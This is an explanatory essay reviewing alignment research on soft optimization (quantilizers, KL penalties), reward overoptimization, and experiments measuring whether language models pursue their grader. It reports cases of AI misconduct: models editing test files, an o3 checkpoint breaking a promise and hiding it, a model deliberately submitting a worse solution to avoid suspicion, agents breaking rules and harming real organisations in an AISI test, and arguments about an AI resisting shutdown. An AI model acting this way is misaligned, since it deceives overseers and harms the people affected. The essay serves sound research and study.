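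In a simple version, which Taylor had already worked out, developers know that the score is off by at most ε on average across ordinary plans. A quantilizer's expected true value is then at least its expected score minus ε/q. Lowering q raises the expected score but also raises ε/q, so the best q balances the two. If developers know that the score is more accurate, they can justify a smaller q, which means harder optimization. For the 10,000 plans, the best q is about 14 percent, which gives an average value of about 8.6. If only one plan in a million were bad, the best q would be about 1.4 percent and the average value about 9.9.

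Gillen's own version gives the AI a probability distribution over what people might value and a measured bound on how well that distribution predicts the value of ordinary behaviour. The AI then looks for the way of acting that does best in the worst case the bound allows. This is often a quantilizer, but when the estimates for the top-scoring actions are especially uncertain, it can be better to exclude the very highest-scoring actions as well as the low-scoring ones.

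Soft optimization is a precaution in case an AI's beliefs about its evaluator's errors are wrong. An AI with perfectly calibrated beliefs about those errors wouldn't need it, because it would lower suspicious scores, much as Smith and Winkler recommend, and then take the best plan.

The measurement is hard because the average error in a sample is a poor guide to rare disasters. Suppose developers check 100 randomly chosen plans and find nothing wrong. They can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about 3 percent of plans are bad. If a bad plan could be overrated by 1,050 points, the average error could be as high as 31 points, and a cautious developer would have no grounds for selecting at all. Developers would have to check about 30,000 plans and find nothing wrong to lower that 3 percent limit to one in 10,000.

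Situations unlike anything in the training data are a more basic problem. Gillen accepts that the bound gives no useful information in these situations and that safety there depends on how the AI generalizes. He hopes that an AI can at least learn to be less certain the further it gets from familiar outcomes, which seems easier than learning all of human values. That would make the AI less effective in unfamiliar situations, as intended, but only if it recognizes that they are unfamiliar.

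### A penalty for drifting away

Developers of language models already use a kind of soft optimization. They start with a model whose behaviour is reasonable, train it to get higher scores from a reward model, and subtract a penalty for moving away from where it started. The penalty uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, between the new behaviour π and the base behaviour π₀:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a)).

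This is zero when the two are identical and grows as π gives more probability to actions that are rare under π₀. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. If an action has a probability of 1 in 1,000 under π₀ and is certain under π, the value is log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. A quantilizer is log(1/q) nats from its base distribution, which is 2.3 nats for q at 10 percent.

Training with the penalty aims for the highest value of

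E[score] − β KL(π‖π₀),

where β sets how much drifting costs. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one action to another can't improve the total, so score(a) − β log(π(a)/π₀(a)) must be the same for every action. Solving for π(a) shows that it is proportional to

π₀(a) exp(score(a)/β).

This exponential makes the rule much less cautious than it looks. With the 10,000 plans and β = 1, always choosing the bad plan gives a score of 50 and a penalty of 9.2, for a total of 40.8. No behaviour that avoids the bad plan can total more than about 7.7. The best policy under the penalty therefore has only about a 4 in a quadrillion chance of picking any other plan.

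Raising β never makes the KL rule much better than random choice. At β = 10, the rule picks the bad plan about once in 117 times and its average value is −2.8. The best setting is near β = 70, where the penalty is so strong that the AI chooses almost at random and gets 4.93 on average, compared with 4.90 for random choice. The quantilizer gets 8.5 because it uses only the order of the scores, so a plan that scores 50 has no more influence than one that scores 10.1. Capping the scores at 10 would raise the KL rule's average to about 8.0 at β = 1, but this works only if developers know that no plan is truly worth more than 10.

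The same arithmetic came up in an exchange between Wei Dai and a commenter who thought that arguments about argmax were out of date. The commenter said that practical AI has to cope with noisy estimates, so it will use something like *softmax*, which picks options with probabilities proportional to exp(score/β). Dai asked what would change for an AI with a flawed utility function that someone orders to shut down. If the AI estimates that staying on is vastly better, it will stay on with a probability close to 1 under softmax too. Softmax differs much from argmax only when options have similar scores. At β = 1, an option that scores one point higher than its only rival gets chosen 73 percent of the time, and one that scores ten points higher, 99.995 percent of the time.

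The commenter replied that uncertainty about the distant future would make the differences between scores less clear, so AIs with many different goals would all try to keep their options open and their influence high. The commenter considers this good news because small errors in the goal would then matter less. That may be right, but an AI that seeks influence whatever its goal might still resist being shut down.

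### A curve that rises and falls

The effects of optimizing too hard show up in practice. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments, then optimized language models of the GPT-3 generation against the smaller ones. The true score first rose and then fell. When they selected the best of n answers, it closely followed

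R = d(α − γd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and γ are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain peaks when d = α/2γ and disappears when d = α/γ. In terms of KL divergence, an AI that goes four times as far as the best stopping point has lost everything it gained.

Larger reward models and more data gave better results. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, the KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early, and it didn't measurably improve the true score at any given distance from the starting model. They warn that this could depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar curve for methods that learn from people's preferences without a separate reward model.

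### Rare but enormous errors

How badly this can go depends on how often the score is wrong by a huge amount. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compares errors with light and heavy tails. Very large errors are extremely rare when the tails are light, as in a bell curve, and less rare when the tails are heavy.

Suppose the chance that an answer's score is too high by more than t is 1 in t³, which is a heavy tail. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. A model that produces such answers 1 percent of the time raises its average score by at least 10, with a KL penalty of about 0.15 nats. Larger, rarer errors can produce the same gain with a smaller penalty. Errors above a million occur once in 10¹⁸ answers, and producing them once in 100,000 times also raises the average score by at least 10, but the penalty is only 0.0003 nats. The other 99,999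 answers can be exactly as good as before, so the model can score much higher without being more useful.

This trick doesn't work when errors follow a bell curve, because larger errors become rare so quickly that reaching them incurs an ever larger KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors have light tails and are independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty can make true value as high as one likes.

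A quantilizer can't use the trick either, because with q at 10 percent it can't make any answer more than ten times as likely. A KL penalty limits only an average, so a very rare answer can become trillions of times as likely if it stays uncommon. But heavy tails can still make a quantilizer useless. If an AI chooses at random among everything above a threshold, and the errors have heavy enough tails and are independent of quality, then raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value back to where it started, because the top scores come from error rather than quality.

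The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested mostly seemed to have light tails. The researchers also searched for strings of text that one of these models would overrate. Putting the best string they found into 1 percent of answers would have required more than 13 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03. This is encouraging, but a stronger search might find worse strings, and the true values of some things have heavy tails too. For example, if developers cap the rewards of a stock-trading AI, it has no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming a ruinous one.

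Light tails can't fully explain the results, since Gao and colleagues saw true scores fall. Kwa and colleagues suggest that, in practice, a reward model's errors depend on the quality of the answer. For example, a reward model could be right on average, but noisy for mediocre answers and exact for very good and very bad ones. With enough noise, the highest scores would all belong to mediocre answers.

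### Looking for the stopping point

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of methods that select among a model's answers, the true reward inevitably rises and then falls as the method optimizes harder for a proxy. It also gives an algorithm for finding the best point to stop.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a model should move from its base, given how much data people have provided. If M is the number of comparisons between answers and K is the KL budget, the true gain grows roughly as

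√min(log M, K).

Moving further is pointless once K exceeds log M, because the comparisons no longer contain enough information to guide the choice. The formula closely fit the paper's experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. It implies that going from a thousand comparisons to a million justifies only doubling the budget and raises the gain by about 40 percent. But the theory assumes that true values follow a bell curve and that an answer nobody compared has average value. It therefore explains why gains stall, but doesn't apply to a list that includes a plan worth −1,000.

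*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how an AI that knows how the world works and maximizes a fixed score for outcomes could cause a disaster. In the paper's model, most outcomes are close to worthless, and designers don't know in advance which ones the AI will be able to bring about. The score therefore has to rank a safe outcome highest in every set of outcomes the AI might be able to reach, and designing such a score takes an impractical amount of information about what people want. In the paper's example, a coding agent runs an energy grid and is scored on outages and simulated tests. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger shutdowns and rewrites the simulator so that its code still passes.

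However, Marklund and colleagues also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law: no matter how little information designers can give, some score and some level of optimization, limited by a KL penalty, will do better than harmless but uninformed behaviour. The proof doesn't show how to find that score or level. Their pessimistic result is also limited, because they assume that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about other outcomes, or reveals something only about those in the same group. Real systems generalize better than that, though Marklund and colleagues doubt that this will be enough.

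Experiments on robots suggest that the useful range can be fairly narrow. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) has a robot's controller propose 75 actions and scores them for success and safety. In one test condition, the robot completed its task safely 43.8 percent of the time without selection and 48.7 percent when it always took the top-scoring action. Choosing at random with a moderate preference for high scores raised this to 53.0 percent, while a very weak preference lost most of the gain. In another condition, with a different kind of error, the same moderate preference helped by only 1.3 percentage points.

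### When the trusted behaviour is only a prediction

The discussion so far has assumed that the base distribution is trustworthy. In practice, the base for a language model is usually a system that predicts what people would write, and its predictions can be wrong. If the predictor gives a 1 in 1,000 chance to something people would never do, an AI can do it every time with a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the base.

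Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that better predictors won't fix this. A careful predictor assigns some probability to people behaving in a new way after an unprecedented event, and it should assign more to simple new behaviors than to complicated ones. Maximizing reward is a simple behavior, so an AI could wait for something unprecedented and then switch to it with only a modest increase in KL divergence, even if the people it imitates would never do so. More training data makes unprecedented events more complicated to describe, which raises the KL divergence of switching, but Cohen and colleagues prove that it rises extremely slowly.

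The proof concerns an ideal predictor that nobody could build, so the paper also reports an experiment with the language model Mixtral. One copy played a student, and another was trained as a teacher that earned more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded. The teacher had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a conversation. It learned to say nothing, which tended to make the student say nothing back. The student's silence counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and once the pattern had started, continuing it used almost none of the KL budget. Another language model judged the original teacher better than the trained one in 85 percent of comparisons for the smaller budget and 89 percent for the larger.

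The AI teacher had found a behavior, staying silent, that the predictor allowed but people wouldn't choose. Ten nats of divergence from the predictor is enough to make a 1-in-22,000 event certain, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. Still, a silent teacher isn't a catastrophe, and silence doesn't maximize reward in general.

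One proposal is a more cautious base, which uses several plausible models of the people it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If one of these models is correct, staying close to this base is at least as strict as staying close to the people themselves. When the models disagree too much, the AI asks for help. Nobody yet knows how to build such a base efficiently.

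*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead makes the evaluator more cautious by lowering its scores for answers that are unlike the model's typical ones. That would catch the bad plan on the list of 10,000, but only if the plan looked different from the others.

### What the limit costs

Every method in this family gives up some usefulness, and the loss is greatest on the tasks people most want advanced AI to do. Gillen suggests, as a rough intuition, that a quantilizer drawing on human behaviour with q at 0.1 percent would be about as capable as the best person in a thousand, which would often be very helpful. But if people would come up with a working plan for some hard problem only once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer needs q at around one billionth to choose it reliably. Its guarantee then limits hidden harm only to a billion times that of ordinary human behaviour.

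Shah's objection to Turner, that useful plans require very strong selection, therefore applies here too. Quantilization lets developers see how much risk the selection might add, but it can't make strong selection safe. Developers could make good plans less rare by using a better base distribution, such as the work of leading experts. *When to use quantilization* concludes that the method suits tasks where doing somewhat better than a person is enough, and leaves open whether any of those tasks are important. Cohen and colleagues similarly expect their cautious imitator to allow only "decently-superhuman performance".

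Limits that sacrifice this much are tempting to remove. Gillen acknowledges this about his own proposal, but hopes that a value of q based on evidence would be harder to dismiss than one picked by hand. Dai worries that an AI that doesn't maximize would lose to one that does, if both started with the same resources. That doesn't follow if the maximizer's score has serious errors, because the maximizer would then be competing to carry out the plan worth −1,000. But it could still win resources before anyone noticed.

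### Would a soft optimizer stay soft?

An AI designed to optimize only part of the way could still build a maximizer, which has no such limit. The worry is greatest for a *satisficer*, an agent that accepts any plan that scores above some threshold. Building a maximizer is an excellent way to get above the threshold, so a satisficer might well do it. MIRI argues that a quantilizer could avoid this, because it would rarely hand its decisions to a maximizer if doing so was very unusual in the base distribution.

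That depends on who the base distribution imitates. Suppose 1 percent of the plans in that distribution involve building a powerful optimizer, and these plans score highest. A quantilizer with q at 10 percent would choose one of them 10 percent of the time, and with q at 1 percent it would choose one every time. AI engineers build powerful optimizers as part of their job, so a distribution that imitates them would contain many more of these plans than one that imitates ordinary office workers, who almost never build them. The guarantee still holds when the distribution imitates engineers, but its baseline is then a group of people who were already taking a serious risk.

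A quantilizer also wouldn't protect its limit the way Gandhi protects his values by refusing the pill. It judges plans by its score, and a plan to remove the limit may score very well, since a maximizer would get more of whatever the score measures. Only the rarity of such plans in the base distribution makes the quantilizer unlikely to choose one. Gillen agrees that quantilizers aren't always stable in this sense, and suggests also penalizing plans that would give the AI much more power than expected. One reader told him that quantilizing agents can be stable, and mentioned unpublished work by Alex Appel.

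A KL penalty affects how a model changes during training, but the finished model doesn't have to contain anything that limits its own planning. Gillen notes that an AI trained to optimize softly might learn to optimize hard and hide it.

Giving an AI a modest goal doesn't make it optimize less. An AI whose goal is to make a trillion paperclips, with no credit for any more, may still estimate some chance that people will shut it down before it finishes. If it maximizes its chance of success, it has a reason to stop them, even if that only raises the chance from 99.9 to 99.99 percent. A quantilizer with the same goal would be much less likely to do so, provided that people who want paperclips hardly ever try to disable everyone who might interfere.

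## Whether reinforcement learning produces models that pursue their grader

Developers can limit how much training changes a model, but they also need to know what the trained model pursues. A model with good habits and one that pursues the score can behave the same way during training, so researchers have to run experiments to tell them apart.

The claim that models "seek reward" can be weak or strong. Suppose a model draws two of the 10,000 plans from the earlier example at random and submits the one it predicts its grader will prefer. It picks the plan worth −1,000 only once in 5,000 tasks. A model that treats a high score as its goal might search through 500 plans for the highest-scoring one, and it picks the bad plan in one task out of 20. The AI in the fragility argument compares every plan using the same evaluator and picks the bad one every time. An experiment that offers only two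 options can't distinguish these models, because all three would choose the option with the higher predicted score.

### Planting a belief about the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* describes the most careful attempt so far to measure how sensitive models are to a grader. Researchers from OpenAI and from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published it in July 2026. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, the scoring program of a test, or a monitor that watches the model after release. High scores alone don't make a model reward-seeking, because it can earn them without representing reward at all. Turner made this point when he argued that reward is not the optimization target.

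Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. A user asked an unreleased version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number. The prompt also contained a stray block of metadata about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4.

Examples like this show that reward-seeking happens, but mentioning a grader in the prompt is a poor way to measure it, because a capable model may suspect it is being tested. In one such experiment, GPT-5.5 favored the grader over users by 40 percentage points. When the researchers added one line labelling the task "subtle_bug", it favored users by 5 points.

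So they changed what the models believed before the test. They had a language model write thousands of fake academic papers, news articles and company memos, and trained the models on these as if they were ordinary text. Most of the documents concerned trivial points of programming style, such as whether to build a list with a single line of Python (a "list comprehension") or a loop. One fake transcript of a staff meeting described double quotation marks as a core value of OpenAI's leadership. The documents covered only what people and graders wanted, not what other AIs did, because the models might simply have copied that behavior.

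Planting one belief at a time didn't work. The researchers trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which EU law favoured comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law and started writing comprehensions. A model that only wanted to help users could likewise guess that users want whatever the grader rewards.

The final design therefore gives each model a conflict to resolve. One copy of a model reads about 9,200 documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. Another copy reads equally many in which the preferences are the other way round. Both copies then do the same programming tasks. If R₁ is the share of solutions with comprehensions when the grader prefers them, and R₂ is the share when users prefer them, the measure is

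gap = R₁ − R₂.

The gap is 100 points for a model that always follows the grader's preferences, −100 for one that always follows users' preferences, and zero for one that writes comprehensions 70 percent of the time whatever it has read. A rate that starts near 0 or 100 percent can't move much closer to that limit, so the researchers often compare log-odds, log(R/(1 − R)), instead of rates.

The researchers tested the method on three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, each trained to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version favoured the party it had been trained to please. The grader-pleasing version favoured the grader over users by 81 points. The evidence from the user-pleasing version was less convincing, since it leaned slightly towards the grader on three other sets of tasks. The original model had already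 favoured the grader, and the training to please users had been less effective than the training for the other two versions.

### A promise to a supervisor

The main results come from four checkpoints (saved snapshots) of o3 from training aimed only at making it more capable, and none had received safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law.

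The gap probably did not grow just because later checkpoints absorbed documents better, since that should have widened the other gaps too. Those gaps changed little, whether the documents set users against the leadership or either of them against EU law. The growth was clear on short Python tasks and weaker on some others, including a set of more realistic programming exercises.

Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty, because quotation marks don't matter much. In this test, a coding agent needs a restricted tool to finish its task, and a supervisor will grant access only if the agent promises never to use the tool. One copy of each checkpoint had read that the grader rewards finished tasks while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other copy had read the reverse.

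The late checkpoint broke its promise 87 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the early checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. Believing that the grader rewarded finished tasks rather than honesty multiplied the odds of promise-breaking by about 2 for the early checkpoint and by about 68 for the late one.

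The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it read any of the documents, so they didn't make it dishonest. They showed that it would mostly stop if it thought the grader cared. The 9 percent isn't especially reassuring either, because the leadership in that version of the documents wanted the task finished, so the model was again following the grader against its developer. A developer who saw only this copy would have found a fairly honest model and had no way of knowing what its honesty depended on.

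The same pattern appeared in a test where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. In one transcript from the promise test, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure, even if the agent finishes the task. It then worked out that the grader runs unit tests, which it couldn't pass by admitting failure. It broke the promise without telling anyone.

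These results establish sensitivity to the grader in the late checkpoint about as well as a behavioural experiment can, but they come from a single training run and fairly short tasks. The method also worked only after extensive adjustments to the documents and training recipe, so a small gap in another model might only mean that the model hadn't learned the documents' content.

### Models that had learned to cheat

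Redwood Research supplied two models it had trained on coding tasks by rewarding every solution that passed the tests. Both had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. If they had learned only this, documents about comprehensions should have affected them no more than they affected the original models.

The documents had a larger effect on models trained to cheat. On short Python tasks, training to cheat raised the average gap for gpt-oss-120b from 33 to 86 points. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. Redwood had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b adopted cheating more thoroughly, which is mild evidence that the gap measures something real. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so at least gpt-oss-120b seems to have learned something broader than how to edit them.

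A model can cheat without seeking reward. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped, out of habit, without considering what its grader will reward. A model that does seek reward may never cheat if its grader is good.

Models from the AI company Anthropic, like those from OpenAI, have shown signs of reward-seeking. Anthropic reported that early snapshots of its Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and adjusted their answers accordingly. A monitor that reads the model's internal activity also found signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In another case from Anthropic, a model obtained the correct answers without permission and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score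 "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Anthropic has some evidence that a model's awareness of a grader affects its behaviour, though being aware of a grader isn't the same as working for its approval. When researchers suppressed the internal signals of grader awareness in Claude Fable 5, the model earned less reward on its training tasks. The changes were mostly superficial. The model showed fewer of the habits of style and presentation that graders encourage, but Anthropic found no marked change in its tendency to misbehave. The signals were weaker in ordinary use than in the relevant training tasks.

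That last finding fits a caveat in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. When it chats, a model might rely on rules of thumb about what satisfies people, and it might reason about graders only when it gets a programming task like those in its training. The researchers therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input, and make no claims about its behavior on other kinds.

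### Habits that outlive their purpose

In the summer of 2026 nostalgebraist, the blogger who described wrapper-minds, argued that this dependence on context is the most important fact about current models. He used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol almost every day and had never clearly seen it cheat, although METR, an organisation that tests AI, had recorded a higher rate of cheating for it than for any other public model tested in the same way. The model gave good advice on software design, for instance, where there was no hidden answer to find. Someone who knew only METR's result would expect the model to be nearly useless, because it would treat every request as a test with an answer key to steal.

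The explanation begins by distinguishing reflexes from flexible pursuit. A reflex is a habit, instilled by reward, that stays the same whatever the model learns about its situation. In flexible pursuit, the model adapts to evidence, so when one route to a high score fails, it looks for another.

Many of the annoying things that models do in ordinary use look like reflexes. Claude Fable 5 has verbal tics that graders presumably liked during training. If a user convinces it that a phrase is irritating, it will accurately explain why the phrase doesn't work on that user, then use it again. A model that was flexibly trying to please would stop. Redwood has complained about models presenting sloppy work as success, and to nostalgebraist this looks like the same kind of reflex, because the model keeps doing it even when it plainly displeases the person it is working for.

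As an example of a harmless reflex, nostalgebraist imagines that every training environment had the same security flaw and that exploiting it always helped. The model might then start each job by typing the command that exploited the flaw, even on machines where it does nothing. This would be odd, but a model that can't adapt the command to a new machine won't be able to break into other systems.

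On this account, models actually pursue scores when a task looks graded. Such tasks have a clear goal, some measure of success and usually no person to talk to, so models can probably recognize them easily. Similarly, students can work out what an examiner wants at school and later do a job without looking for a marking scheme. Nostalgebraist has noticed that a model asked to raise a numerical score focuses narrowly on the score and exploits every weakness in the scoring. When it gets the same criteria as a description of what the user wants, without a number, it uses much better judgment. The observation was informal, and nostalgebraist presents the general idea as a hypothesis that someone should test.

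The belief experiments partly separate reflexes from flexible behaviour. A model that writes comprehensions out of habit does so whatever it has read about its grader, so a reflex produces no gap. The 78-point gap in promise-breaking is therefore evidence of flexible behaviour. But the method can't detect reflexes, so a model with a gap of zero could still have many bad habits from its training.

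Researchers who worked on the same o3 run found a more striking case of flexibility. They hid a hint about which answer would earn reward in code written in a programming language designed to be almost unreadable. The late checkpoint decoded the hint by reasoning alone and followed it. When the prompt warned that people would review its reasoning if it used the hint, it sometimes used the hint anyway, and sometimes decided that the warning was a bluff. A fixed habit could not produce this behavior, which supports the stronger claim that models sometimes pursue reward within a task. The released version of o3, which had undergone safety training, followed such hints less often.

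### Schoen's reply

Bronson Schoen, a co-author of the belief study, thought nostalgebraist was wrong about the facts and gave personal experience too much weight. In Schoen's view, models fairly regularly exploit their scoring in everyday programming, as Redwood and others have found, and the evidence that they adapt to what they think a grader will reward grows with each new model.

Schoen also didn't find it puzzling that a model gives good design advice without cheating. Nostalgebraist had assumed that nobody could train a model on software design directly with a grader, so the skill must have spread from other tasks without the cheating. But AI companies commonly have one model write a list of criteria and another score answers against it, and Schoen would be surprised if they never did this for software design. If they do, the model may give good design advice because that is what its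 grader rewarded.

Good behaviour on tasks with no obvious score can't show whether a model still cares about scores. A model that gives sound advice might be seeking a grade, following a good habit or trying to help, and someone would have to change its beliefs about the grader to find out which.

The two did not settle the main question, but they were closer on it than they first seemed. Nostalgebraist already accepted that models adapt to their beliefs about graders, agreed that cheating in everyday programming may be common, and claimed only that cheating depends on the context. Schoen found that claim reasonable but much weaker than the impression the original argument gave, and complained that it was hard to extract a prediction that could turn out false.

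Other readers suggested explanations that don't involve graders. Tasks that look graded also tend to be long, and the model works on them unsupervised. One programmer was usually happy with models when checking in often, but after leaving one alone with a few hundred tests, found that it had disabled 15 as "impossible" and written the expected answers to ten others into the code. Another reader thought that models cheat only when a task is too hard for them. Separating these explanations would take an experiment that gives a model the same job with and without a visible score, while keeping length, difficulty and supervision fixed.

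A third reader questioned the idea that models pursue scores whenever they notice a grader. Developers also use language models to grade personality and style. These graders can probably be manipulated, yet nobody seems to have reported models making elaborate attempts to take them over. Perhaps a few pleasing phrases are already enough for full marks, or perhaps models learn elaborate ways of pursuing scores only from the kinds of task where these have worked.

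### Cheating in tests after training

If models learn to pursue scores, they should do it in tests that weren't part of their training. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight such tests for *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, several of them unrelated to programming. One checks whether a customer-service agent, which must give every customer a link for rating its work, leaves the link out more often with angry customers. In another, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording a sale that doesn't count. Every leading model they tested, mostly from 2025, exploited the scoring at least some of the time in a majority of the tests. Grok 4 did so most, and two Claude models least.

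They also compared four pairs of open-weight models. In each pair, one model was produced by training the other further, including with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. This training raised the rate of exploitation by 32 to 170 percent. On average, the rate roughly quadrupled in the programming tests and rose by 43 percent in the others. This suggests that the tendency spreads beyond the tasks where a model acquired it, but unevenly, as nostalgebraist would expect. The experiment can't show whether the models had learned to cheat during training or had picked up a general style of reasoning that makes cheating more likely.

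One of their experiments bears on whether such exploits are reflexes or deliberate. Extra time to think might lead a model to reconsider a reflex, but it might also help a model that exploits its scoring on purpose to do so better. All six models that they could test this way exploited more with a high reasoning setting than with a low one, although the difference was small in some cases and each model showed the opposite pattern in at least one test. The two Claude models cheated at least as much with no reasoning as with a lot of it. So some exploits are probably reflexes and others deliberate.

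Telling models not to use a particular exploit almost eliminated it in the sales test but made much less difference in the programming tests. The models may have kept using it there out of a fixed habit that instructions don't change, or because they wanted a high score and still had to pass the tests to get one. The same ambiguity weakens nostalgebraist's reading of the faults that persist in ordinary use after a user objects. To tell a habit from pursuit of a high score, an experimenter has to change what the grader rewards, which nobody does in ordinary use.

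A low rate, like those of the two Claude models, also doesn't prove that a model isn't pursuing high scores. A model that pursued them would behave well if it recognized that it was being tested for cheating. The models in these tests very rarely wrote that someone might be evaluating them, but Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could see only part of most models' reasoning, and a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. If the late o3 checkpoint had inferred that such a test rewarded honesty, it might have looked much better than it was.

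### Rules and real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, looked for cheating in its own tests of cyber-security skills, counting any action that went outside the permitted scope or broke an explicit rule. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. The resulting rates are minimum estimates because an automated monitor may have missed some cases. Two of the models often broke rules they had understood. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol would raise concerns about a forbidden action and then carry it out anyway, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but made exceptions for itself.

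AISI's *Incident Report* describes a more serious case, which came to light in July 2026. During a routine cyber test, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The agents had access to the open internet, and AISI had switched off some of their safety filters. Cyber Daily reports that AISI had also set up the tasks wrongly, leaving them with no apparent solution, and that this pushed the agents towards more transgressive attempts. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told.

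This is close to the situation in which nostalgebraist would expect the worst behaviour. The task had a clear goal and looked graded, the agents worked alone, and every legitimate approach failed. The agents also adapted to what they found, so they weren't acting on reflex.

In October 2026 AISI published an investigation of why one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, had behaved this way. Even if the agents believed they were in an exercise where nobody could get hurt, their targets were real people and organisations, so the effects of pursuing a score can extend beyond the test. Ordinary work can also look like a graded task, because, as Nostalgebraist points out, many people now give agents a stated goal and run them in a loop until they reach it.

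### From one score to every plan

There is now good experimental evidence that some models are sensitive to a grader, and reasonable evidence that models sometimes pursue a score flexibly within a task. But the fragility argument requires more than this, namely an AI that ranks every outcome it could bring about by a single standard, searches very widely, and chooses the highest-ranked outcome it finds.

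None of these experiments shows such a ranking. The late o3 checkpoint chose between keeping a promise and breaking it, or between two kinds of quotation marks. What it pursued also changed with the task, from even numbers to passing tests to honesty. One could describe all of this as a single fixed goal of getting whatever the current grader rewards, but that goal doesn't specify what the model would do without a grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* warns about this because nothing would then tie the model's behaviour to what its developers intended. For the same reason, we can't infer a preference about the distant future from a model's pursuit of a high mark today.

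The experiments don't rule out a deeper goal either. A model might want approval for its own sake, or because a model with good marks keeps its values and gains influence later. Both kinds do what they think the grader rewards for as long as the grader matters to them, so both produce the same gap. Researchers tried to work out which kind the late o3 checkpoint was, but almost any question led to pages of reasoning about what the questioner really wanted, which they could interpret in nearly any way they liked. They doubted that a model of its ability was coherently pursuing a hidden long-term goal, but they based this on its limited skill at long tasks, and newer models are far better at those.

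An AI that pursues only its score on the present task would be less dangerous than one with plans for the whole future, and Carlsmith has suggested that it would be easier to work with. But it can still search widely. The model that searched 500 of the 10,000 plans picked the disastrous one in one task out of 20. With enough time and computing power to search 5,000, it would pick that plan in half of its tasks, even though nothing that happens after it is graded affects its choice.

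## Whether behaviour fits a single goal better as models grow more capable

If AI is heading towards one fixed goal, language models' behaviour should fit a single goal better as the models improve. Researchers who tested this reached conclusions that seem to conflict, mostly because they measured different things.

Suppose people keep asking a model where to eat, and its answers don't seem to come from one fixed ranking of restaurants. Three faults could explain this, and the AI in the fragility argument has none of them. The model could be making random errors, so that it prefers the Thai restaurant to the Greek one but sometimes says "Greek" anyway. Asking it five times and taking the most common answer would mostly fix that. Its preferences could also be inconsistent, so that it picks Thai over Greek, Greek over Korean, and Korean over Thai, however often anyone asks. Or it could be optimizing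 weakly, so that it has a consistent ranking with the Thai restaurant at the top but suggests the Greek one because it didn't consider the Thai one.

### How much of the error is random?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied random error. They wanted to know whether AI systems that fail do so by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions don't further any goal. They gave each question to a model many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

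error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. A model that consistently pursued a wrong goal would have a large bias. The researchers' measure, *error-incoherence*, is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10.

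| Model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 15 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0% |
| 11 or 15, equally often | 9 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| 9 or 11, equally often | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The third model is by far the most accurate, but it has the highest possible error-incoherence because the measure depends on the kind of errors a model makes, not on their size.

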